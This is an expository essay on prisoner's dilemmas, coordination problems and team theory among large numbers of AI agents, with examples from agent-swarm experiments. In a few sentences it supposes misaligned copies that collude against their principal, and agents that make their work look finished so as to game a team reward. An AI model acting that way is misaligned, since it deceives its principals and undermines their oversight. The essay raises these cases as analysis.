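# Prisoner's dilemmas and coordination problems among large numbers of AI agents

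## Shared payoffs and the prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. In a coordination problem, the parties want the same outcome but must find a way to act together to produce it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, covers both. Its usual examples involve people, firms or states, but the same situations can arise among AI agents, which are AI systems that choose actions such as buying, booking or running code.

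AI agents are likely to meet one another in large numbers, because software is easy to duplicate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of running instances. Each instance chooses its own actions, so two instances of one model count as two agents. Hammond and colleagues call it miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to reach a good outcome, and conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The distinction matters because a remedy for miscoordination can be useless against conflict.

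### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In the textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) define a game by a finite set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every possible combination of actions. The number measures how much the player values the result, counting everything it cares about, so it need not represent money or self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that people who rationally pursue goals of any kind may all achieve less than if they had not done so. Two agents that raise money for different charities can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma.

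A strategy is a player's rule for choosing an action, which may involve choosing at random. A set of strategies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium (or simply an equilibrium) if no player gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown illustrate the prisoner's dilemma with two people who share a network. Both use TCP, the protocol that governs internet traffic, and each chooses between a correct version that slows down when the network is congested and a defective version that never slows down. The payoffs are delays in milliseconds, written as negative numbers. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

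| | Other runs correct version | Other runs defective version |
|---|---|---|
| **Run correct version** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **Run defective version** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

If the other user runs the correct version, switching to the defective one cuts a user's delay from 1 millisecond to 0. If the other runs the defective version, switching cuts it from 4 milliseconds to 3. The defective version is better either way, so both users choose it and wait 3 milliseconds instead of 1. That outcome is the only equilibrium. Any two-player game has this structure if each player prefers being the only defector to mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and mutual defection to being the only cooperator. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked with the RAND Corporation, tried such a game on two colleagues in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two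 prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

The matching game in the same textbook has two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules.

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two numbers in every cell are equal, so this is a common-payoff game, which Shoham and Leyton-Brown define as a game where, for every combination of actions, all players receive the same payoff. Neither driver can gain at the other's expense, but they may still crash. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, and the payoffs favour neither. Driving on the left is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to act together, which works only if everyone follows it.

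Conversation before the choice shows how far apart the two games are. If one driver calls out "left", the other has every reason to believe it and to keep left as well. Among agents with the same preferences, Hammond and colleagues note, one can announce its action and the rest can follow, because the leader has no incentive to lie and the followers have none to deviate. The network users can talk too, but a promise to run the correct version does not change the table, and each still gains by breaking it. (If they expect to meet again, with no known last meeting, cooperation can become an equilibrium, since each can punish a broken promise later. The examples below concern a single round.)

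Most situations lie between identical and opposed payoffs. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges games on a line from pure common interest, through a broad middle of mixed motives, to pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game. Both users prefer two correct versions to two defective ones, so they have some interest in common.

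### One hundred agents and a pool

The many-player relative of the prisoner's dilemma is the social dilemma: a game in which each player gains by defecting, yet all do worse if all defect. Economists usually study it as a public goods game. Suppose 100 agents each hold 1 unit of some resource, and each may keep it or pay it into a pool. An operator multiplies the pool by 10 and divides the result equally among all 100 agents, including those that paid nothing. In the form that Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, give for this game, an agent ends up with

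1 − (own payment) + (10/100) × (sum of all payments).

A self-interested agent, one that counts only its own payoff, works out that paying 1 adds 10 to the pool, of which 0.1 comes back. It loses 0.9. The number of other agents that pay makes no difference to this loss:

| Other agents that pay | Payoff if this agent pays | Payoff if it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 6 |
| 99 | 10 | 10.9 |

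Every self-interested agent therefore withholds, and each ends with the 1 it started with. If all had paid, each would have ended with 10, a net gain of 9. The example meets the three conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists for a many-person prisoner's dilemma in a strong sense. Each extra payment makes every other agent better off by 0.1, withholding always makes the agent that withholds better off by 0.9, and each extra payment raises the sum of all payoffs by 9.

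*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing large groups of agents, states the general condition in terms of the gain from deviating. This is the amount one player's payoff rises if it alone changes its action when the group is at its best outcome. In the pool, the payoff rises from 10 to 10.9. As long as the gain is positive, the best outcome for the group cannot be an equilibrium, even if everyone prefers it to what they get instead. *Institutional AI* predicts that the most significant safety problems of AI agents will come from situations of this kind. The algebra does not establish that forecast, since it only shows what follows if agents' payoffs have this structure.

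The dilemma disappears if the pool stays the same but every agent cares only about the group total, meaning the sum of all 100 payoffs. A payment takes 1 unit from the agent that makes it and returns 10 to the group, so it adds 9 to the total whether or not the other agents pay. Paying is therefore always the better action, and all 100 agents pay without needing trust or a prior agreement.

The best outcome in this game can be an equilibrium even if agents still give some weight to their own payoffs. Apt and Schäfer define a game's selfishness level as the smallest share of the group total that must be added to each player's own payoff to make the best outcome an equilibrium. For the public goods game it is (1 − c/n)/(c − 1), where n is the number of players and c is the multiplier. With 100 agents and a multiplier of 10, it is 0.9/9, or 0.1. Contributing one unit lowers an agent's own payoff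 by 0.9 and raises the total by 9, so a weight of 0.1 on the total exactly offsets the loss, and any larger weight makes contributing strictly better.

Apt and Schäfer find an infinite selfishness level for their version of the tragedy of the commons, in which players overuse a shared resource. When the group uses the resource at the best rate, one player can gain a little by using slightly more, and the group's total falls by far less than that gain. As long as the player still counts its own payoff separately, no finite weight on the total removes the temptation to overuse, so payoffs must be shared entirely. An agent that cares mostly about the group and a little about its own score can thus cooperate fully in the pool and still overuse a common resource, which is a reason to be careful with the phrase "cooperative agent".

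The pool is also unusual in that its payoff rises smoothly with each contribution. Some tasks need a minimum number of contributors. A task that needs ten yields nothing with nine, and extra contributors don't increase the payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the small-number version the volunteer's dilemma. An agent in such a task wants to contribute only if its contribution is the one that reaches the minimum. If it cannot predict what the others will do, it may well stay out, and so may everyone else.

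### One hundred agents and two data formats

Suppose the same 100 agents have a task with a common payoff. Each must save its part of a large job in format A or format B, without consulting the others. If all 100 choose the same format, the parts fit together and every agent receives 1. Otherwise the job fails and every agent receives 0. No agent can gain by defecting, and it is hard to say what defecting would mean in this task.

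If 100 agents each flip a fair coin to choose between A and B, the chance that all choose A is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the chance that all choose B is the same. The chance that they all match is therefore 2⁻⁹⁹, or about 1.6 in a million trillion trillion. Even if each agent independently picks A 99 times out of 100, all of them match only about 37 percent of the time.

Playing an equilibrium does not guarantee the group a good outcome either. Suppose 60 agents have chosen A and 40 have chosen B. No agent can produce a full match by switching alone, so none gains by switching, and this failed outcome is an equilibrium. The same is true of every other split except 99 to 1. It is also an equilibrium for every agent to flip a coin. The two good outcomes here are equilibria, unlike the good outcome in the pool, but so are an enormous number of bad ones.

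Adding the line "use format A" to every agent's instructions can be enough to solve the problem, since an agent that wants the job to succeed has no reason to disobey it. But a self-interested agent told to "pay 1 into the pool" does have a reason to disobey, because it still keeps 0.9 more by not paying.

The format task and the pool in which all agents value the group total are both common-payoff games, but only the format task is hard. Paying into the pool is an agent's best action whatever the others do, whereas the right format depends entirely on what the others choose. A shared payoff guarantees that the agents agree on which outcomes are good, but not that they know which action to take.

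Some common-payoff tasks require agents to make different choices. If 100 agents have 100 files to check and all reason alike, they may all open the same file. They need symmetry breaking, which is any method that lets agents that reason alike take different parts of a task, such as assigning each agent a different number.

### The stag hunt

Between the prisoner's dilemma and the matching game lies the stag hunt, which takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it. Either can leave and catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these typical payoffs:

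| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If one hunter goes for the stag, the other gets 4 by joining in and only 3 by hunting hare, so neither has a reason to stop cooperating once both are doing it. But a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 75 percent likely to cooperate. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and so puts the odds at even, expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and chooses the hare. Game theorists call hare hunting "risk-dominant" here.

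Cooperation becomes much riskier as the group grows if success needs everyone, as when a single polluter can spoil a lake. Suppose 100 agents face the same payoffs: 4 each if all cooperate, 0 for a cooperator if anyone drops out, and a guaranteed 3 for any agent that drops out. If the agents act independently, cooperating is worth the risk only when each of the others is at least about 99.7 percent likely to cooperate. An agent could therefore prefer full cooperation to every other outcome and still sensibly drop out.

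Communication helps more in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. Dafoe and colleagues describe the announcement "stag" as self-committing. If the partner believes it, the partner's best reply is to hunt stag, which makes hunting stag the announcer's best action too. The obstacle to cooperation is doubt about the other player, which information can reduce.

The stag hunt also qualifies the general claim in *Institutional AI* that the individual and group optimum diverge in mixed-motive games. It is a mixed-motive game because the hunters' payoffs are not identical, yet the best outcome for the group is an equilibrium. Low cooperation in an experiment is therefore ambiguous on its own. Agents that withhold cooperation may be exploiting the others, or they may expect the others to withhold it. An experimenter has to know the payoffs, and preferably the agents' expectations, to tell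 which.

### Same code, same goal, same principal

Discussions of AI agents often conflate three ways in which agents can be "the same". Agents have shared code, and are called copies, if they run the same model or program, though their instructions and information may differ. They have the same goal, in the sense that matters for a common-payoff game, if they rank all outcomes identically. They have the same principal if they act on behalf of the same person or organisation. Agents can easily be the same in one of these ways but not another, as the following cases show. The cases assume that agents pursue what they are scored on.

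| Situation | Same code? | Same goal? | Same principal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm runs 100 copies of a model and scores them all on whether the project succeeds | yes | yes | yes |
| A firm runs 100 copies of a model and scores each on its own sales | yes | no | yes |
| A buyer and a seller use copies of one model to bargain with each other | yes | no | no |
| A firm puts models from two developers on one project and scores both on its success | no | yes | yes |
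| Two owners' cars, with different driving software, meet on a narrow road | no | nearly | no |

The bargaining copies are the case people most often misread. Both may have the instruction "get the best price for your client", word for word, but their payoffs still conflict because "your client" refers to a different person in each. Hammond and colleagues distinguish symmetric objectives from identical ones. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win have symmetric objectives. They would be playing a common-payoff game only if their objectives were identical, as when they are on a team that wins or loses the prize together.

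A single principal does not guarantee a shared payoff either. A firm that scores each copy of an agent on the sales that copy makes gives the copies a reason to take customers from one another. Researchers who train groups of agents choose explicitly whether the agents share a reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a fully cooperative setting, in which every agent receives the same reward signal (R1 = R2 = … = RN), and a mixed-motive setting, in which each agent has its own reward signal and social dilemmas can arise.

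Agents with the same stated purpose can still prefer different outcomes. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025), a position paper, gives a cooperative or mixed-motive example in which agents share the high-level objective of delivering aid effectively while they negotiate over airspace, routes and resources. If each agent is responsible for its own district, they will not all rank the possible allocations the same way.

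An aligned agent pursues what its principal wants, so aligned agents with different principals need not share a payoff. Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between an agent and its principal vertical, and the relation between several principals horizontal. Successful alignment gives an agent and its principal a common interest, but it doesn't change the horizontal relation. Suppose the 100 agents at the pool serve 100 different households, each of which cares only about its own resources. A perfectly aligned agent withholds because contributing would leave its household 0.9 worse off, so better alignment would make agents withhold more reliably.

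Agents that share a payoff can still all be misaligned. A hundred copies that have learned the same wrong objective face no prisoner's dilemma among themselves and may cooperate very well in ways that harm their principal. Hammond and colleagues classify such unwanted cooperation as a form of collusion.

### What each view of cooperation answers

The main views on how to get large groups of agents to cooperate address different problems, and some of the disagreement between them comes from overlooking this. Giving all agents a shared objective is meant to remove the gain from defecting. It removes that gain completely in the pool, but agents in the format task had nothing to gain from defecting in the first place.

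One view is that shared code makes cooperation rational even when agents' payoffs differ. This depends on whether knowing that it faces a copy of itself gives an agent a reason to cooperate. A related question arises when each agent can read the other's program before acting. An equilibrium among such programs is called a program equilibrium.

Even agents with identical payoffs can fail to choose compatible actions if they have had no chance to agree beforehand. Training for unfamiliar partners addresses this problem. Researchers use the term "zero-shot coordination" for success at a first meeting with an independently trained partner. They test for it by comparing a team's score in self-play, where the partners trained together, with its score in cross-play, where the partners come from separate training runs. A much higher self-play score suggests that the agents learned private conventions.

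Rules and roles imposed from outside can select a convention, change agents' payoffs, or do both. For example, a rule that names format A gives agents that already want to match a convention to follow. A fine for withholding changes an agent's payoff, and in the pool it has to exceed 0.9 before a self-interested agent strictly prefers to contribute.

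## The view that a shared objective removes the dilemma

When the 100 agents at the pool valued only the group total, all of them paid in, without promises, trust or punishment. One view of large agent groups generalises from that case. It holds that if a single developer or firm gives all its agents the same goal, no agent can gain at another's expense. The remaining tasks are to find a good plan, get information to the agents that need it and stop them from duplicating one another's work. On this view, these tasks may be hard, but like other engineering problems they can be solved with better training and more computing power.

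### Team theory

The mathematics behind this view is much older than AI agents. The economist Roy Radner published a paper on team decision problems in 1962, and he and Jacob Marschak developed the subject in the book *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They define a team as a group whose members have different information but a common goal. Suppose two agents rent servers for one firm, and one sees the day's demand in Europe while the other sees demand in Asia. Each follows a decision rule that sets how many servers it rents for every level of demand it might see. Each agent's only payoff is the firm's profit, which depends on demand in both regions and on how many servers each agent rents. The best team plan is the pair of rules with the highest expected profit.

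The best plan for a team is always an equilibrium. To prove this, let u be the payoff that all the agents share, and let P be a joint plan with the highest possible expected u.

1. Suppose P is not an equilibrium. Then some agent can raise its own expected payoff by changing its part of P while the others keep theirs.
2. That agent's payoff is u, so the changed plan has a higher expected u than P.
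3. No plan has a higher expected u than P. The supposition is therefore false, and P is an equilibrium.

The proof holds for any number of agents, regardless of what each of them knows. It also covers agents that change their plans together, since a change that benefited any subgroup would raise u for everyone. The argument fails at step 2 for self-interested agents at the pool, because an agent can gain by withholding while the group loses.

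The proof shows that agents have no reason to leave the best plan once they are following it, but not that they will find it. They may settle on a worse equilibrium, as in the format task. Radner identified a class of teams in which this can't happen. In these teams, each member acts once, without affecting what the others observe, and the team's costs are smooth and strictly convex, which roughly means that they form a bowl with one lowest point. The best plan is then the only one that no member can improve by changing only their own part.

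A small example shows why the shape matters. Suppose both server agents know that the firm needs 10 units of capacity. They rent a and b units, and the firm's cost is

(10 − a − b)² + a² + b².

The first term is a penalty for missing the target, and the other two are rents that climb steeply with the size of each order. If the second agent rents nothing, the first does best to rent 5. The second agent's best reply to 5 is 2.5, the first agent's best reply to 2.5 is 3.75, and the orders converge on 3.33 each. This is the cheapest plan overall, and the agents reach it although each adjusts only its own order. They can't approach the best plan gradually in the format task, because there is nothing between format A and format B. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that finding the best plan for teams in general is NP-hard, which means that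 no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Team theory also explains why messages are useful to agents with a shared goal. If sending messages takes no resources, extra information can't lower the expected payoff of the best team plan, because the members can always choose rules that ignore it. Players with opposed interests have no such guarantee, since revealing information can hurt them, as when a poker player shows their cards. If every member knew everything that any member knew, the team would face the same problem as a single decision-maker who controlled all the members' actions. In practice, messages take time and attention. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report on experiments by the developer of the Claude models, notes that for AI agents, passing on context takes about as many resources as acting on it.

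### Setting one goal for many agents

Firms made up of people only approximate a team, because employees also care about pay, promotion and free time, and may withhold information that reflects badly on them. Economists who built on team theory therefore looked for pay rules under which employees would do best by accurately reporting what they know.

A developer of AI agents can intervene much earlier, by choosing the reward that shapes the agents in training and then running as many copies of the resulting model as it likes. According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their context (the text they are working from), their scaffolding (the software that connects the model to tools and other agents) and the underlying model. A firm can make all of these nearly the same for every agent, which no employer can do with its staff. Agents also have no salary to negotiate or career to protect. These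 differences are the strongest practical reason to think a group of AI agents could come closer to Marschak and Radner's ideal than any human organisation has.

The developer has to base the team reward on the whole result, not on each copy's own sales as in the earlier example. Even then, training doesn't guarantee that a model acquires the goal the reward was meant to express. For example, copies might learn to make their own part of a project look finished if that usually led to a high team score.

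The argument also assumes that one party sets the goal. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a commentary on large groups of agents, calls a swarm "multi-principal" if several users give it instructions, and notes that those instructions may conflict. A developer could train all the agents in such a swarm on one team reward and still have to decide whose instructions count towards it.

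### Training agents as a team

Joint training is the usual way to turn a shared objective into coordinated behaviour. A developer places several instances of a model in one environment and gives them a task and a tool for messaging one another. When they finish, a grader scores the joint result, and every instance receives that score as its reward. The learning algorithm then makes the choices that preceded high scores more likely and those that preceded low scores less likely. The developer repeats this over many tasks.

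Agents can learn to divide work in this way without anyone writing a rule for it. Suppose a group has to answer ten questions within a fixed budget. If two agents research the same question, they waste effort and the group scores lower. If each agent first posts which question it is taking, the group scores higher, and training reinforces the habit of posting. A message that takes its sender time but helps another agent also raises the sender's reward, though it might lower that reward under individual scoring.

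A team reward makes it harder to learn who did what. If 99 agents do excellent work and one does nothing, all 100 receive the same high score, and training may reinforce the idleness along with the work. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It resembles free-riding but has a different cause. The idle agent would increase its own payoff by helping, but the team reward doesn't give it a clear enough signal to learn this.

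In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, expected joint training to replace the hand-written roles that developers then relied on. Its main example was Claude Research, a product in which one Claude model directs several others. Anthropic had written roles such as "search subagent" and "citations subagent" into the prompts, along with rules for how many subagents to start. The system beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal research test, but used 3.75 times as many tokens, the units of text that language models read and write. Epoch AI argued that agents with detailed knowledge of a task will eventually choose the roles and number of agents better than developers can in a prompt written in advance. It conceded that the large gains come only on tasks that split into parts with little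 shared context. It believed that most economically relevant tasks are of this kind, but did not measure how many are.

OpenAI has since moved in the direction that Epoch AI predicted. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built systems that play poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy, gave interviews in September 2026 that the newsletter Understanding AI reported on. He said the company now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to achieve objectives together. He called this behaviour very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

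Brown's description fits training on a team reward, but it also fits a mixture of individual and group rewards, so OpenAI's agents may not have a common payoff in the strict sense. This uncertainty weakens their successes as evidence for the shared-objective view. The agents' capacity to organise is less in doubt. In July 2026, during an attack on the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI agents formed teams and divided up the work without being instructed to.

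### Ten thousand agents and a proof

OpenAI's largest reported swarm worked on a mathematics problem. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. According to OpenAI's proof, it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents ran on a model that is not available to the public.

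The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* describes how the agents worked in groups whose members could communicate and run code. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI began with smaller groups on easier problems, including nearly 100 agents that spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations. The 10,000 agents then spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, exchanging 2.7 million messages and producing roughly 130 billion tokens.

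These totals average 270 messages per agent, or about three an hour, and one message for every 48,000 tokens of output. Unless the messages were very long, the average agent devoted nearly all of its output to its own work. A few agents may have done most of the coordinating, but the figures look more like many parallel investigations with occasional reports than a continuous conversation.

Mathematicians mostly accept the theorem. After the swarm finished, another AI model spent 17 hours expressing the result in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs mechanically, and the code compiled. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the community seemed to agree that the proof was correct, but he and others found the 166-page paper extremely hard to read.

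Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, then compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the two do not match. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and so proves something weaker. Another estimate differs in both content and proof. They argue that a successful check of the code gives no assurance about a written argument that the code doesn't follow, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

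Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless believes the code reflects a real solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The Clay Institute had not accepted the result when OpenAI announced it. In late November 2026, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only one of the seven problems solved.

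If the theorem stands, a very large group of agents pursued one goal for several days and produced something of great value. How much the group contributed is much less certain. Understanding AI reports that Brown gives most of the credit to the underlying model and less than 10 percent to the use of many agents. He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI had not run the comparison because of its cost. Understanding AI contrasts this with a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, in which teams outscored single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. This suggests that teamwork can add more than speed, though the evidence covers only a few tasks.

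### Forty-five agents and a search for software flaws

Anthropic's report includes a comparison that the mathematics result lacks. Anthropic ran 45 agents, each on its own virtual machine, and connected them through a shared forum. All 45 received the same prompt, which asked them to find vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was new and valid.

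For comparison, Anthropic used its standard method, in which independent agents each search an assigned section of code and do not communicate. These are the results for the model Claude Mythos Preview, with the last two rows calculated from the others:

| | Coordinating swarm | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Found by both methods | 12 | 12 |
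| Found by this method only | 254 | 9 |
| Found per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The swarm used about four times as many tokens, but the larger budget doesn't explain the whole difference. The swarm found new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so it would have found about 64 after 6.5 million tokens, three times as many as the independent agents.

Much of the swarm's remaining advantage came from where its agents searched. Anthropic had told the independent agents to search the core directories of each project, while the swarm could search wherever it expected to find the most. About half of the swarm's finds lay outside the core directories. When Anthropic counted only finds inside them, the two methods seemed to find vulnerabilities at comparable rates per token. The published totals put these rates at very roughly 5 finds per million tokens for the swarm and 3 for the independent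 agents, though the second figure rests on only 21 finds.

The swarm's freedom to choose its targets therefore seems to have mattered a lot. The experiment can't separate the effect of that freedom from the effect of communication, because no group of independent agents had the same freedom. The swarm's agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability, which suggests that they did more than search at random. Anthropic predicts that specialisation and coordination will eventually dominate uncoordinated search. But the swarm missed 9 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, so Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary.

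The task is also well suited to a shared objective. The group's result is close to the sum of what each agent finds, since two different vulnerabilities are worth about as much together as they are separately. Only duplicates reduce the total. An agent can therefore do useful work while knowing almost nothing about the others' plans, and it can prevent much of the duplication by posting on a forum which code it is searching. As Anthropic notes, an agent that misses a bug doesn't directly undermine another agent's work. Many valuable jobs have this structure, including large literature searches and software tests, and for them the claim that only engineering remains is quite persuasive.

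The search did not test whether a shared objective can overcome a temptation to defect. The independent agents were also looking for vulnerabilities, and neither method gave an agent a reason to work against the others. The methods differed in whether the agents could communicate and choose their targets. The results also do not carry over to tasks in which one agent's mistake can spoil another's work. Anthropic's agents did far worse when they had to build a computer game together.

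## Why agents with the same objective still fail to coordinate

Anthropic's agents could search for software flaws almost independently, but the parts of a computer game have to fit together. Anthropic gave swarms of agents 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository to build a text-based fantasy game. The games were consistently bad, which Anthropic attributes partly to the models' poor taste. The agents also struggled to combine their work. Those running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 made conflicting edits to the same files, then abandoned many of the changes. Agents on the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 had agents that edited the same files and still merged most of their work.

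The task did not reward agents for getting in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues, like Dafoe and colleagues before them, hold that agents can fail in this way even when they agree completely about goals. Hammond and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. Agents may adopt strategies that work well separately but conflict when combined. The credit assignment problem may keep them from learning to work together. Or they may have met too rarely to learn how their partners behave.

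Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Their disagreement with the shared-objective view is therefore narrower than it first appears, since everyone accepts that a common goal doesn't ensure coordination. The two sides disagree about how much of the remaining difficulty better training can remove, and how much comes from the structure of the problem and would trouble even very capable agents.

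### Equally good plans

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis describes a problem from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To go on talking, exactly one of the two people had to call back. If both called, each got a busy signal, and if neither called, nothing happened. Two AI agents that lose their connection halfway through a job face the same choice:

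| | Other reconnects | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Reconnect** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Wait** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent that reasons perfectly about this table will find two equally good plans and no reason to choose one over the other. If each agent independently reconnects with probability p, they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Two such agents that have only the table and use the same rule for choosing will therefore fail at least half the time on their first attempt.

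The people of Oberlin settled on a rule that when a call was cut off, the original caller would call back. The rule works because it depends on who placed the call, which both parties know and which has nothing to do with the payoffs. Lewis's account of convention generalises from such cases to say that people follow a convention because they expect others to follow it.

People can sometimes make matching choices without a rule. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking a group of people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate beforehand. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points. They stand out to people with a similar background. His respondents came from New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive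 at Grand Central. AI models trained on much the same text may also share focal points, but models with different training may not.

Skill alone protects an agent less in common-payoff games than in games of pure conflict. Hammond and colleagues point out that in a two-player game of pure conflict, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. A developer can therefore perfect a chess program without knowing whom it will play. Common-payoff games offer no such guarantee, because a strategy that is ideal with one partner can be useless with another.

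They demonstrated this with two versions of GPT-3.5 that had to make way for emergency vehicles. They trained one on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers built the clash into the models, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such clashes occur in practice, but it does isolate the cause. Each model had learned a workable rule, but the two rules conflicted, and more practice with the same rules would only have made the clash more reliable. One line of instructions can prevent this failure, as in the format task, if someone supplies it before the agents meet. Agents that meet as strangers need another way to choose a convention.

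### Partial views of one situation

Even agents that settle on a plan beforehand may struggle to find the best one. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives the example of two robots that must meet as quickly as possible on a grid. Each robot knows its own position but can't see the other, and its attempts to move sometimes fail. If one robot gets stuck, the other should perhaps travel further to meet it, but has no way of knowing that its partner is stuck. A good plan has to specify what each robot should do after every sequence of positions it might observe, while allowing for everything that might have happened to its partner.

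The standard model of such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. For two agents it consists of:

- a finite set of states of the world, one of which is the starting state
- a set of actions for each agent
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both agents' actions
- one reward, which depends on the state and on both actions and which the agents share
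- a set of observations for each agent, with the probability of each pair of observations
- a horizon T, the number of steps before the process ends.

A local policy tells an agent what to do next, given everything it has observed so far. The decision problem is whether any pair of local policies has an expected total reward of at least K.

The number of candidate plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose two agents each have two possible actions and receive one of two signals after each step. Over five steps, a local policy must specify an action for each of 31 possible histories, so each agent has 2³¹, or about 2 billion, possible policies, and there are about 4.6 billion billion possible pairs. Over ten steps, the number of pairs has 616 digits.

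A single agent with incomplete information has just as many policies, but it can simplify planning by summarising everything it has seen as a set of probabilities over the possible states. Neither robot can do this on its own, because its best move depends on what its partner will do, which depends on what the partner has seen. The planner therefore has to choose the two policies together.

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), showed how much this matters. They compared the worst-case difficulty of planning under different conditions, assuming that the horizon is shorter than the number of states:

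| Agents | What they observe | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One | The full state | P-complete |
| One | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more | Enough to determine the state if they combine their observations | NEXP-complete |
| Two or more | Possibly too little to determine the state even together | NEXP-complete |

The labels name classes of problems, and "complete" marks the hardest problems in each class. A computer can solve any problem in P in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE sets a similar limit on memory instead of time. NEXP contains the problems that an imaginary machine that always guesses correctly could solve in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different, so no algorithm can solve every decentralised problem in polynomial time. If NEXP is also larger than ordinary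 exponential time, as most complexity theorists believe, the worst cases take more than exponential time. In the third row of the table, the agents' observations together reveal everything, yet the problem is as hard as when they don't, so dividing the information between agents is enough to make planning this difficult.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can cover a square board if only certain types may be neighbours. In the task, the environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile. If both agents received the same square, they must name the same tile, and if their squares are adjacent, the tiles must be compatible. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they work out a valid tiling of the entire board beforehand and both answer from it. The width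 of a board a million squares wide takes only about 20 binary digits to write, but a tiling of that board has a trillion entries.

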